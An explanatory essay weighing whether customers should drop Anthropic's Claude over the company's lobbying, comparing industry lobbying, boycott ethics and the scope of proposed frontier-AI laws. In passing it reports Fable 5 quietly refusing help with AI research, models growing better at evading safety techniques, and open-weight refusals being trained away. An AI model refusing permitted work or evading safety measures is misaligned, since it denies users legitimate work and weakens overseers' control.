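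The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio reached a similar conclusion about working for these companies. In October, Transformer, which also published Hashim's article, ran an interview with him under the headline "If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies". An employee's departure probably matters more than a customer's, because a skilled researcher is much harder to replace than a subscriber.

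How Anthropic spends its customers' money also supports this case. Someone who subscribes at $100 a month pays $1,200 a year, and less than $2 of that goes to Anthropic's known political spending. The company's largest expense is computing power, much of which runs Claude for customers rather than training new models. But if only a fifth of the subscription paid for developing new models, that would still be $240 a year, about 145 times the political share. Anyone who buys Claude to fund the campaign for regulation would do far better to donate the money directly.

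### Whether buying from the better company improves the others

The case for buying Claude therefore depends on its effect on competitors. In what Amodei calls the "Race to the Top", Anthropic adopts a responsible practice and attracts people who value it, and competitors copy the practice to avoid losing out.

His main evidence is about recruitment. When candidates join Anthropic because of a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few people. He claims only that a similar effect sometimes occurs with customers. All of this evidence comes from the person with the most to gain if people believe it, and he names neither the companies nor the practices.

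The public record gives the theory mixed support. Anthropic committed on its own to giving evaluators access similar to an employee's, and a White House accord later recommended similar steps for the whole industry. OpenAI's amendments to its Pentagon deal also fit the theory, although criticism from the press and its own employees could be enough to explain them, without the loss of customers. But when Anthropic took a different position from Google and OpenAI on the Massachusetts proposal on independent evaluators, neither company followed it.

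Anthropic's promise to pause is the clearest evidence against the theory that a good example brings competitors up to the same standard. If the theory were right, Anthropic should have been able to keep its commitment while others adopted it. Instead, the company weakened it as competition intensified. Competitors will probably copy a practice that is inexpensive or helps them recruit, but a company that promises to stop training could lose its place at the frontier. Customers can't make up for that loss, which is why people who favour a pause want governments to impose it on every company at once.

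Buying Claude does not necessarily pay for faster development. Someone who moves a $20 subscription from ChatGPT to Claude does not change total customer spending on frontier AI. The move could still speed up the field if it strengthens the leading company and the others spend more in response, but nobody can measure that effect from one subscription. For someone who will use a frontier model anyway, even a small influence on competitors is a reason to prefer the company with the better policies.

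The objection is stronger for someone who would otherwise buy nothing, because their Claude subscription adds money to the AI race. They could avoid paying a frontier company if they could manage without AI or with a small open-weight model on their own computer. But a supporter of strict rules may dislike the most capable open-weight models, because nobody can withdraw them if they turn out to be dangerous.

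If customers who care about safety all avoid every AI company, the companies will have less reason to compete for their approval, and the remaining customers will reward speed and price. Advocates of a halt can answer that safety-minded individuals were never going to outspend the large businesses that supply most of the revenue. That is probably true, but it also means that their leaving will not noticeably slow development. Refusing to buy makes more sense as a matter of conscience, or as part of a political campaign, than as an attempt to deprive the companies of revenue.

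Much of the disagreement is about what makes frontier AI dangerous. Amodei thinks the risk depends heavily on the choices of the people who build it. If he is right, it matters a great deal which company leads. But if no company, however careful, yet knows how to control much more capable models, moving money from a careless company to a careful one does little good. Someone unsure which view is right could reasonably use Claude for work that needs a frontier model, spend no more on it than necessary, and support binding rules through politics.

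People who want stricter rules could also criticise Anthropic in public when its conduct falls short. The company promised to revise its draft bill within three days of the leak, after safety advocates argued against it rather than cancelling subscriptions. Anthropic needs these people's good opinion more than its competitors do, because its reputation for safety helps it recruit. They can therefore influence its policies whether or not they pay for Claude.

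## The case that a company's policy views are no reason to avoid its products

Many customers use the model that works best for them and treat the company's views on legislation as a separate matter, even when they think those views are wrong. They don't accept that a company's politics should affect what customers buy, an assumption shared by people who cancel Claude because of Anthropic's lobbying and people who subscribe because of it.

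### Judging a tool by what it does

The software developer Simon Willison had wanted Anthropic to drop Fable 5's refusals to help with AI research. On 2 August 2026 he described the open-weights letter as an attempt to head off government limits on open models, which he called "a reasonable consideration" after what had happened to Fable 5. He also noted that Anthropic had not signed the letter. Three days later he published an article about making a raccoon heist game with Fable 5.

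The three cloud companies that resell Claude signed the open-weights letter that Anthropic did not, even though Amazon, one of the three, is Anthropic's largest investor, according to State of AI's *Everyone Signed the Open-Weights Letter Except Anthropic* (2026). None of them treated the disagreement as a reason to stop selling Claude. They earn money from those sales, so their decision is better evidence of their interests than of their ethics.

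The argument is that a customer pays for work, and Claude writes the same code whether Anthropic is lobbying for a law or against it. Most people know nothing about the political views of the firms that make their tools, and nobody thinks them negligent for not finding out. A customer who leaves also gets a model they like less and has to learn how to use it, while someone cancelling a $100-a-month plan withdraws less than $2 a year from Anthropic's known political spending. Contractors and managers have a further reason to stay, because they choose tools for clients or employers who may not share their politics.

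Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, does not hold this view, although he defended Anthropic in October 2025, when David Sacks was accusing it of regulatory capture. Hoffman thinks a company's conduct should affect who supports it, and he thinks Anthropic's conduct is good. Nolan (2025), in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*, quotes him calling the company "one of the good guys" and notes that his venture capital firm, Greylock, has invested in it. 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* includes the rest of his post, in which he said that some other AI companies chose to disregard safety and added, "So is choosing not to support them."

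Judging only the tool is a mistake because an AI company's opinions can change the tool. The maker of a closed model can alter it at any time, unlike the maker of a hammer, who can't change it after selling it. Anthropic's fear of an AI race led it to campaign for rules and also to limit Fable 5's help with AI research. A business that plans to build on Claude for several years should therefore want to know what Anthropic believes, because those beliefs help predict how it may change the product.

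Customers have only a limited reason to study a company's policy views. Someone on a monthly plan can wait and cancel if an unwelcome restriction arrives. Some of the lobbying also doesn't affect the product. Tighter controls on selling chips to China, for example, would not change how Claude answers a question.

Taken literally, the principle is also too broad, since it would give customers no reason to avoid a company that bribed officials if its model worked well. A more defensible version is that lawful, open advocacy on a disputed question is not enough to make a good product unacceptable. That version fits Anthropic's published proposals better than the federal bill the company was quietly promoting before Politico obtained it.

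### Every large AI company lobbies

A customer who leaves Claude for another large company's model will still be buying from a company that lobbies. The lobbying amounts below are from Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026), and the lobbying subjects are from Axios' two reports on the companies' filings.

| Company | Federal lobbying, April to June 2026 | Subjects listed in its filings for the first half of 2026 include |
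|---|---|---|
| Meta | nearly $6 million | online child safety, privacy, encryption, AI transparency, energy infrastructure |
| Alphabet, which owns Google | $5.3 million | online child safety, copyright, chips, AI workforce training |
| Microsoft | about $3 million | AI in education, tax, digital trade, software patents, copyright |
| Nvidia | $1.25 million | export controls |
| OpenAI | $1.2 million | copyright, cloud computing, cybersecurity, privacy |

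Anthropic spent $1.97 million on lobbying, which placed it between Microsoft and Nvidia. Counts of lobbying spending vary, probably because they include different subsidiaries and outside firms, but Axios's lower figure for Google would not change the order. Meta still led in the third quarter with $5.9 million, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026).

The older companies also have far more lobbyists in Washington. Issue One counted 324 lobbyists working for these five companies and Anthropic in the second quarter, 111 of them for Alphabet. Fortune (2026) reported 88 for Alphabet in the first quarter.

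Lobbying is only part of the industry's political spending. Quartz (2026) reported that AI interests had committed at least $265 million to super PACs by July, ahead of the midterm elections. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* reports that Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft had promised money for President Trump's new White House ballroom.

A customer who leaves Claude because they think AI companies shouldn't use their revenue to influence lawmakers, and then subscribes to Google's Gemini, has moved to a company that spends more than two and a half times as much on lobbying. A smaller fraction of each payment probably goes to lobbyists, because Google's revenue is so much larger, but that is little reassurance to someone who objects to corporate influence as such, who would have to avoid every company in the table.

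Most critics of Anthropic can answer that they object to what it lobbies for, which can't be learned from lobbying totals or lists of subjects. Nvidia and Anthropic both list export controls, but Anthropic wants tighter ones, which would hurt Nvidia. Meta and Google both list online child safety. Issue One, which campaigns against corporate influence, accuses Meta of trying to add language to a children's safety bill that would have given the industry "total legal immunity" from claims over child safety and privacy. That is an opponent's description, but a customer who believes it could reasonably think worse of Meta's $6 million in lobbying than of Anthropic's $2 million. Someone who thinks pre-release testing would destroy open models could reasonably think worse of Anthropic's.

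Customers who object to a company's lobbying can ask themselves whether they would also leave a company that lobbied just as hard for a law they liked. If so, they object to lobbying itself, and consistency requires them to leave the other companies that lobby too. If not, they object to the particular law, and pointing out that everybody lobbies doesn't address their objection.

Campaigners often make an example of one company because they can't fight every company at once. That would be a practical reason to start with the biggest spender or the company with the worst aims. Anthropic is not the biggest spender, so a campaign that singles it out would still have to show that its proposals are worse than what Meta or Google wants.

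### Where the money goes after a switch

It can be hard for customers to tell whether they have stopped paying Anthropic. Meyer's *"We Don't Use Anthropic." Think Carefully Before You Put That In Writing* describes a friend whose company received a letter from a customer aligned with the US government, ordering it to stop using all Anthropic tools. The friend wanted to agree at once, but Meyer advised against it because the company couldn't verify such a promise. He estimates that, besides the cloud services that resell Claude, hundreds of other firms' products run on it without advertising the fact. Some programs choose between several models while they work, so even their users may not know which one answered.

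Someone who cancels a Claude subscription and then uses Claude through Amazon or a coding tool is still paying Anthropic, even though another company sends the bill.

Google owns part of Anthropic. Meyer, writing soon after the Pentagon dispute, put the stake at 14%, though later share sales may have changed that. The stake entitles Google to part of Anthropic's value but does not send Gemini subscribers' money to Anthropic, so a customer who moves from Claude to Gemini stops funding Anthropic unless Google later invests some of that money there. Shared ownership matters more when someone leaves Gemini for Claude because they dislike Google's politics. They still help Google, which gains both as a shareholder in Anthropic and by selling it computing power.

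Anthropic spends much of what its customers pay on computing power from suppliers that include Google and Amazon, so those customers also help support other companies' lobbying. Quartz reports that Amazon spent $4.36 million on federal lobbying in the second quarter, more than twice as much as Anthropic.

Meyer compares the order his friend received with company bans on open-source software two decades ago, which failed because the software was already inside commercial products. The comparison is a good warning to a business that has to sign a guarantee, but an individual who just wants to give Anthropic less money doesn't need one. They can cancel their subscription, choose a different model where their tools allow it and accept that a few requests may still reach Claude. Running an open-weight model on their own computer would also cut the payments for those requests.

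### What companies learn from being punished

Customers might also decide not to avoid a company's products because of the effect on other companies. Sacks accused Jack Clark of fear-mongering within a day of Clark's call for openness in October 2025. If customers also punish companies that admit danger and accept rules, sensible executives will conclude that it is safer to say nothing.

The prospect of losing customers can evidently discourage a company from adopting a safety measure. OpenAI held back its text watermark when some users were saying they would use ChatGPT less because of it. The same prospect could also discourage a company from revealing a problem. Critics learned of Fable 5's hidden limit on AI research because Anthropic had described it in the model's system card, and a company that published less might have escaped the backlash.

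404 Media notes, however, that many of the AI industry's strongest critics consider its warnings of danger self-serving, because they make the companies seem more valuable and powerful and help the established ones shape regulation. It adds that the charge would be more compelling if it came from people other than Sacks and Elon Musk, who had gained influence by working directly for the president. If the warnings attract customers and investors, a company that loses some business over them may only be losing an advantage it gained by exaggerating.

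Both sides can be right, because only some admissions also promote the company's product. When a company announces that its model is powerful enough to help build a weapon, it also advertises the model. It gains no such advantage by revealing that it planned to secretly weaken customers' answers, or that its models have become better at evading safety techniques. Customers who want honest companies should be slow to punish this second kind of disclosure. They can still object to the conduct disclosed, as Fable 5's critics did, and Anthropic responded to them by making the safeguard visible rather than by publishing less.

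Law can also make companies reveal things that customers might punish them for, as California's SB 53 does for safety protocols and securities law does for serious risks to a company's business. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the Federal Trade Commission demanded that month that OpenAI and Anthropic hand over documents on recent security incidents. But they describe the White House's policy that autumn as a voluntary programme of self-policing, so the public still depended partly on what the companies chose to reveal.

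Lobbying is still open to criticism. A customer can welcome a company's frankness about its models but oppose a bill the company supports. Customers who leave need to tell the company which of the two was the reason, because a manager who sees only that revenue fell after a frank safety report may well blame the report.

### Leaving law to elections and legislatures

On another view, disputes over what the law should be belong in politics, where each citizen has one vote. In a market, people have as much influence as they have money to spend. An Anthropic customer paying $10 million a year spends as much as more than 40,000 people on the $20-a-month plan. A group may also use its buying power to promote a policy that other people hate. Stanford CDDRL's *Is Ethical Consumerism a Form of Vigilante Justice?* asks whether, if it is acceptable for customers to press companies to treat animals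 better, it is also acceptable for them to put pressure on pharmacies.

The philosopher Waheed Hussain worked out this concern in a 2012 paper, "Is Ethical Consumerism an Impermissible Form of Vigilantism?" He argued that the way a society changes matters as well as the result. If a rich person bribes officials to spend more on health care for the poor, the policy may be an improvement, but the method is still wrong. He thought customers should meet democratic standards when they use their buying power to make others serve a moral or social cause. Fink and Schubert, in *The Morality of Price/Quality and Ethical Consumerism*, quote his six conditions, which can be applied to someone who leaves Claude to make Anthropic change its lobbying:

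1. The pressure must not deprive anyone of basic liberties. A cancelled subscription doesn't. A campaign powerful enough to drive Anthropic out of politics would come closer, because lobbying is a form of political speech.
2. The aim must be to advance a reasonable idea of the common good. Keeping capable models available to everyone would qualify, but lower costs for the customer's own start-up would not.
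3. The formal democratic process must not already have dealt with the issue. California has passed SB 53, so customers shouldn't use their spending to undo that decision. Congress had not settled the federal question by early December 2026, though its members had introduced at least 99 bills related to AI by October, according to a count cited by POGO.
4. A suitably representative and deliberative process must guide the pressure. A person who cancels alone has no such process. An organised campaign could have one, but it would need to consult more people than its own supporters.
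5. That process must produce standards and arguments on which legislators could base a law. The open-weights letter did this to some extent, for instance by distinguishing ordinary distillation from unlawful copying. A post announcing a cancellation rarely does.
6. The effort must aim to raise awareness and, if necessary, get the issue onto the legislative agenda. Santiago Valdarrama's public explanation helped with awareness. A silent cancellation would not have.

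A lone customer who wants to force Anthropic to change its position therefore fails at least the fourth condition and probably the fifth. But Hussain meant the conditions only for people who try to change others' behaviour through economic incentives. Fink and Schubert note that he set aside customers who want to avoid complicity or express a view. His argument doesn't cover someone who cancels because they don't want to contribute even 20 cents to the lobbying.

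Customers who buy on price and quality are also exempt from the six conditions. Hussain argued that markets rely on their choices to match what people want with what others can supply, and that the benefits are large enough to justify a departure from democratic ideals. Fink and Schubert think this gives motive too much weight. Suppose two software developers who pay the same amount for Claude switch to Moonshot's Kimi K3, one to save money and the other to stop Anthropic's lobbying. The company loses the same amount from each, but only the second developer has to satisfy the conditions. That developer could avoid them by caring only about price.

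They also point out that one person's purchase rarely gives a large company a real incentive to change, while purchases made on price alone can transform a society. Hussain himself credited such purchases with creating new forms of work and new cities. Their criticism seems right, because if the concern is unaccountable power, the conditions should apply to customers who have power, whatever their motives. A bank that could change Anthropic's position on a bill by threatening to withdraw a large contract should worry a democrat more than Valdarrama does.

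Many customers also don't face a choice between voting and shopping. In *Ethical Consumerism*, MacDonald and Barry (2018) defend what they call market vigilantism, and count consumer pressure as one way of trying to improve the world, alongside activism, volunteering and donations. An American can both write to a senator and cancel a subscription. A software developer in Germany or India can't vote for Congress, so leaving the matter to elections gives them no say, even though Congress's decisions may determine which American models they can use.

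#### Whether lobbying is the kind of wrong that justifies a boycott

In *Boycotts and the Social Enforcement of Justice* (2017), the philosopher Linda Radzik starts from wrongdoing instead of democratic procedure, examining collective boycotts of those whom people hold responsible for an injustice or other wrong. She argues that whether a boycott is justified depends on both whether the moral criticism is reasonable and what the boycotters are doing by withdrawing.

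Her account may not justify leaving over lobbying, because asking for a law is not normally a wrong, even when the law would be a bad one. If critics think only that Amodei overestimates the danger from biological weapons, they are alleging a mistake that voters and legislators can correct. A boycott could be an appropriate response if they think Anthropic is dishonestly exaggerating the danger to damage its competitors.

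How much evidence a customer needs depends on their goal. A customer who only wants to stay out of the dispute can act on honest doubt about Anthropic's motives, but one who wants to punish the company, or persuade thousands of others to, is passing judgment on it and should have good evidence of guilt. The company's commercial interest in regulation is grounds for suspicion, but it is far from good evidence of guilt.

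*Dissidents and Innocents* argues that the mildest boycotts need little justification, since people who join them are exercising ordinary freedoms of speech and association. A boycott needs more justification when it coerces members of the boycotting group who disagree with it. An employer who bans Claude throughout a firm for political reasons is doing roughly this, because employees who think Anthropic is right lose the tool too.

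#### Whether a company that spends on politics can complain

Anthropic is badly placed to tell customers that politics belongs in elections, because it has given $40 million to a group that works to influence elections. *Boycotting as Ethical Consumerism* goes further and supports boycotts over companies' political statements. It argues that such statements create an imbalance of power in public debate, and that customers who publicly refuse to buy are engaging in counter-speech. Few individuals could match Anthropic's donations, but anyone with a subscription can cancel it and say why. The same argument would support a public boycott of Meta or OpenAI, but it doesn't apply to customers who leave without saying why.

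Anthropic also cannot invoke the court ruling it won against the Pentagon in August, because the constitutional protection of free speech restrains the government and leaves private customers free to buy elsewhere.

The company has a legitimate complaint when people leave over something it never asked for. Anthropic, for example, said in July that it was not asking for a general ban on open-weight models, so a customer who cancels over such a ban is acting on a false belief. But Anthropic did propose mandatory testing, which might keep the strongest open models off the market, and a customer who cancels for that reason is objecting to a possible effect of its actual proposal.

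## Would the proposed rules favour the companies that ask for them?

Many people who stop using Claude over Anthropic's lobbying believe the rules it wants would shut out its competitors. Anthropic replies that its proposals burden companies like itself and spare smaller ones. The laws specify which companies they cover and what those companies must do, so reading them settles much of this disagreement. The rest depends on predictions about costs, customers and open-weight models.

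### What would count as evidence of capture

In the classic statement of this suspicion, *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit. He reasoned that a few firms with a lot at stake can organise more easily than millions of consumers who each lose a little. He listed four things an industry may want from the state: money, control over who enters the market, measures against substitute products, and help in keeping prices up. Butter producers, for instance, wanted the state to suppress margarine. Open-weight models are a substitute for Claude, so a rule that kept them off the market would be a favour of this kind.

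In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission, described how both groups supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. The Baptists had moral reasons, while the bootleggers made money when legal sellers were closed. Neither the bootleggers' profits nor the Baptists' sincerity showed whether the Baptists were right about drink or whether the laws worked. Anthropic could both fear its technology and profit from rules restricting that technology.

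The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss thought that scholars were too quick to diagnose capture whenever a firm gained from a rule. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013) they asked for three things:

- an account of what the public interest requires
- evidence that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest
- evidence that the industry intended this and did enough to help bring it about

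They also distinguished strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than having no rule, from weak capture, in which the industry makes a rule worse but the rule is still worth having. To establish capture, a critic must therefore show more than that Anthropic would profit from a law. Because a weakly captured law can still be useful, Anthropic can't clear itself just by showing that the law would do some good.

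### Whom the laws cover

Most of these rules identify frontier models by the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. The usual threshold is 10²⁶. Lawmakers then add a revenue or spending test to separate large companies from small ones.

The details of the state laws below come from AGORA's copy of the California law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), and from the law firm Davis Polk's comparison of that law with New York's RAISE Act. *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, describes the July version of that bill. The last two rows follow Hashim and colleagues.

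| Law or proposal | Whom it covers | What they must do | Who is exempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations; full duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | All: publish a basic report on each model and report serious incidents within 15 days. Large: also publish and follow a safety plan and summarise their risk assessments | Companies below 10²⁶ from everything; those with up to $500 million in revenue from the full duties |
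| RAISE Act (New York, from January 2027) | The same thresholds | Much the same, but with 72 hours to report an incident. Large companies also register and share the regulator's costs | The same |
| Anthropic's June 2026 proposal | Companies above 10²⁵ operations that also earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development | Test for four dangers, hire an independent evaluator, publish a risk report every six months, maintain a security programme; the government could block or deter unsafe models | All other companies, from everything |
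| FRONTIER Act (July 2026 version) | Companies above 10²⁶; a large tier above $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending; a very large tier above $5 billion and $10 billion | All: reports on models and incidents. Large: a safety plan and a yearly audit. Very large: continuous outside assessment | Companies below 10²⁶ from everything; smaller companies from the higher tiers' duties |
| MONITOR Act (December 2026) | Companies that release advanced models | Obtain approval before release | Makers of less advanced models |
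| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Frontier AI companies | Admit government evaluators, meet federal safety standards, accept possible limits on the growth of capabilities | AI companies behind the frontier |

Neither state law requires permission to release a model. A company with less than $500 million in revenue that trained a very large model would have to publish details such as its release date, its intended uses and a way to contact the company, which would take perhaps a few days. Whether SB 53 applies depends on how much computing power a company itself uses for training, so a software developer who downloads a large open-weight model and adapts it a little does not become a frontier company.

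SB 53's main exemption became more generous as the bill went through the legislature. In July 2025, California's Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) added a $100 million revenue threshold to avoid overburdening start-ups. Anthropic had published a transparency proposal with a similar cutoff that month, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models*. By September, the legislature had raised the threshold to $500 million and dropped a requirement that independent audits begin in 2030. The committee said these changes responded to the bill's opponents, who included the California Chamber of Commerce and technology trade groups.

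So opponents seem to deserve more credit than Anthropic for the size of the exemption. But Anthropic used the higher figure in its own plan the next June, which would be an odd choice for a company trying to burden small competitors.

Carpenter and Moss also recognised that an industry can capture a law by weakening it. The audits dropped from SB 53 fit this description better than anything left in the bill, since legislators narrowed it because business groups wanted them to. New York made similar concessions. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that an amendment cut the maximum fine for a repeated violation from $30 million to $3 million. Someone worried about industry influence on these two laws has more reason to object to the legislators' cuts than to what Anthropic supported.

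#### The lower threshold in Anthropic's proposal

Anthropic's plan uses a compute threshold ten times lower than California's. In October David Sacks attacked the bill Anthropic had been circulating in Congress because it treated every model above 10²⁵ operations as a frontier model. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he thought some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but he also thought the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

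Sacks is right that 10²⁵ training operations no longer marks the frontier. The research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above that threshold by mid-2025, and OpenAI's GPT-4 had probably passed it in 2023. But under the June plan, a start-up that trains such a model stays exempt until it earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development. Very few companies in Silicon Valley do either. His objection would be much stronger against a law that used the compute threshold alone, as the EU does when it presumes that a model poses a systemic risk.

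The spending test in Anthropic's plan would also cover a company that has billions of dollars from investors but nothing yet to sell. Such a company escapes the full duties in California and New York, however dangerous its model. Covering it makes the plan harder on Anthropic's best-funded new competitors, but the reason is sound, since a model's danger doesn't depend on its maker's sales.

The exemption could shrink later. Anthropic wants an agency to review the criteria at least once a year, and suggests that a capability test might eventually replace the computing-power test, because dangerous models may become cheaper to train. A capability test would protect the public better, but it could also cover a small company that had trained a strong model cheaply, which is the sort of competitor an established company would most like to slow down. The July version of the FRONTIER Act let the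 regulator raise its thresholds, and higher thresholds can only release companies from duties.

### Amodei's claim and Sacks's reply

The argument about who would gain became personal in August 2026. The investor Gavin Baker said on a podcast that people he trusted had told him Dario Amodei thought Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point". Anthropic's communications chief called this "complete and utter nonsense" (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*). Sacks, one of the podcast's hosts, repeated his charge of regulatory capture.

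Amodei answered in a post on X on 15 August that Anthropic tries to design its proposals so that they slow down the frontier companies and give smaller rivals an advantage. He wrote that SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047 "completely exempt" companies below a certain revenue or training cost. The federal tests he favoured would be stricter for frontier models than for those behind them. He also wanted any slowdown of the kind proposed in *Pacing the Frontier* to apply only to the very best models, so that others could catch up.

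His account of SB 53 is slightly wrong, though the mistake makes little practical difference. The law fully exempts only companies below the compute threshold. Companies above it with less than $500 million in revenue must still publish a basic report and tell the state about serious incidents. His broader claim about slowing the leaders holds for every proposal in the table, at least on paper, because the heaviest duties fall on the companies with the most advanced models or the most money.

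Sacks replied that a regulator would be "a DMV for AI", referring to the state offices that license American drivers and are known for long queues. He predicted that models would wait in line for approval while China accepted no such limits. He said both sides consider frontier AI very powerful, but disagree about whether that is a reason to limit its spread or to keep it from being controlled by a few.

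His two complaints are in tension. If approval takes months, it hurts companies that release new models often, including Anthropic. A rule that damages the whole American industry can still help Anthropic if it damages competitors more, but then the critic has to identify those competitors and show how the rule affects them. Start-ups with models behind the frontier would mostly not need approval.

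Kahn answered Sacks with the example of restaurants. Food safety and labour rules probably burden a family restaurant more than a chain, yet San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants and the public is better off with the rules. The example refutes the idea that regulation always ends in monopoly, but it is less reassuring about frontier AI, where a new competitor needs billions of dollars and a single blocked release could ruin it. Kahn also noted that China has stricter rules than the United States on labelling AI-generated content. But those rules are no substitute for pre-release testing, so Sacks could be right about the particular handicap he fears.

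The length of a queue depends on how many models need testing and how many people can test them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that OpenAI's proposed requirement for testing by CAISI, the federal government's AI standards centre, would have real force only if the centre had the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. Because there were only about five frontier companies, the institute thought government testing could be faster and more independent than building a market of private evaluators. An underfunded agency with a wide remit would produce the queue Sacks describes, but a well-staffed one that tested five companies' models probably wouldn't.

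Amodei also made a concession that weakens both men's arguments. He thinks AI tends to concentrate power whatever the law does, because models improve as companies spend more on computing. Ma (2026), in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*, reports Amodei's view that open-weight models only shift some of that power to whoever has the most chips. If he is right, neither exemptions nor compliance costs will make much difference to small companies, because the price of computing power already keeps most of them from building frontier models.

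### What a fixed cost does to companies of different sizes

Critics often argue that large companies can afford regulation and small ones can't. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* claims that only companies with deep pockets, such as Anthropic, could pay for independent testing. Simple arithmetic supports part of this. Suppose that complying with a law costs every company $2 million a year:

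| Yearly revenue | Cost as a share of revenue, no exemption | Cost with an exemption up to $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 4% | nothing |
| $400 million | 0.5% | nothing |
| $600 million | 0.33% | 0.33% |
| $5 billion | 0.04% | 0.04% |
| $50 billion | 0.004% | 0.004% |

Without an exemption, the burden relative to sales is a thousand times heavier for the smallest company than for the largest, which is about Anthropic's size in 2026. The exemption removes the burden from the companies it would hurt most. The company with $600 million in revenue then has the heaviest relative burden, more than 80 times that of the largest. That company is also closer to threatening the leaders than any exempt company is, so a revenue exemption protects start-ups better than it protects serious challengers.

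Even so, a cost of $2 million a year would hardly stop a company that can afford to train a frontier model. If the company had $600 million in revenue, that would be a third of one percent, and the cost would have to reach $60 million a year to take a tenth. Under its spending test, Anthropic's plan would cover a company with $50 million in revenue that spent $1.2 billion on research. For that company, $2 million would be 4% of revenue but less than 0.2% of the research budget.

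Published estimates for laws of this kind are scarce, and $2 million may be too high for a law that mainly requires transparency. In 2025 Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, used several AI models to estimate the work needed to comply with an early version of New York's RAISE Act. The estimates for the first year ranged from roughly 1,100 to 2,800 hours, which would cost $220,000 to $560,000 at $200 an hour. Language models are a weak source for this, but Rinehart is sceptical of AI regulation, and even his estimate amounts to the work of one or two employees.

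Anthropic's June plan would cost more, because it adds outside evaluators, a security programme and regular attempts to break into the company's own systems. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House task force has given frontier companies until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, so some of that spending will happen with or without the plan. Anthropic also suggests paying evaluators from government funding or a common industry fund, which could reduce the cost for a company that had just crossed the threshold.

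The July version of the FRONTIER Act allowed fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, whatever the company's size. Thirty days of the maximum fine for one violation would take 5% of yearly revenue from a company with $600 million in revenue and 0.06% from one with $50 billion. Anthropic wants fines to rise with a company's worldwide revenue, which would be worse for Anthropic and better for smaller competitors.

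Delaying a release could cost a company much more than paperwork. If a new model would earn $300 million a year, each month of waiting postpones about $25 million in sales, more than twelve times the yearly compliance cost in the example. A large company can keep selling its older products in the meantime, but a challenger with one model and limited cash may not survive a long wait. The state laws avoid this problem because companies can publish their reports on the day of release.

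### What happened after the EU's data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives some evidence of how a rule can strengthen the largest firms. It took effect in May 2018 and gave small companies few exemptions beyond some record-keeping. For *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied the outside firms that more than 27,000 popular websites used for services such as advertising and measuring visitors.

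A week after the law took effect, websites were using 15% fewer of these suppliers for European visitors. They were more likely to keep the biggest ones, so a standard measure of market concentration rose by 17%. Google and Facebook gained share relative to the others. The overall changes had disappeared by the end of 2018, though the effect lasted in advertising, which regulators watched most closely.

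The small suppliers lost business through their customers' decisions. A website that feared liability could reduce its risk by dropping obscure suppliers and keeping familiar ones. A legal exemption for small AI companies would not prevent their customers from making similar choices. A bank might insist on a model that had passed federal tests, and an exempt start-up would then have to volunteer for the tests or lose the contract. Anthropic's plan could therefore help large companies more than its thresholds suggest, although part of that advantage would come from having a tested product.

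Other research on the same law found longer-lasting damage. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Rebecca Janssen and colleagues examined 4.1 million apps in Google's app store and concluded that the law drove out about a third of available apps and halved the entry of new ones. But the GDPR applied to anyone who handled Europeans' personal data, including a student with a free app, while the AI laws in the table apply to a handful of companies that train enormous models. The GDPR's effects are a warning about what might happen if legislators removed the thresholds, but they are a poor basis for predicting what SB 53 will do.

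Thresholds can distort a market too. Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen found in 2016 that unusually many French firms had 49 employees, because several labour laws applied from 50. An AI company is unlikely to turn down sales to stay below $500 million in revenue. It could more easily stop a training run just short of 10²⁶ operations, and as training becomes more efficient, the resulting model might be as capable as today's frontier models. This would help a challenger but somewhat reduce safety, whereas critics of SB 53 fear that the law would hurt challengers.

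### The same test for open and closed models

The critics have a much better case on mandatory testing. Amodei proposes the same tests for open-weight and closed models, but the two kinds of model can get different results.

Suppose two companies train models that could give expert help in making a dangerous virus. One wants to sell access to a closed model, and the other wants to publish its model's weights. Under Anthropic's plan, a company would be in violation if an assessment found that its model "as deployed" posed a significant risk of catastrophe, "even taking active safeguards into account". The closed-model company can screen requests, cut off suspicious users and reserve the riskiest abilities for vetted laboratories. An evaluator might then conclude that little danger remains, and the company could start selling.

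A company that releases its model's weights can train the model to refuse the same requests a closed model refuses. But anyone who downloads the weights can train the refusals away and run the model where nobody monitors it. The evaluator therefore has to judge the model almost as if it had no safeguards, and the model would probably fail. The plan's emergency remedy is also unequal, because an agency could order a company to restrict access to a closed model after release but couldn't retrieve weights from people who already had them. Since the regulator couldn't correct a mistake after the weights were released, it would have good reason to be stricter beforehand.

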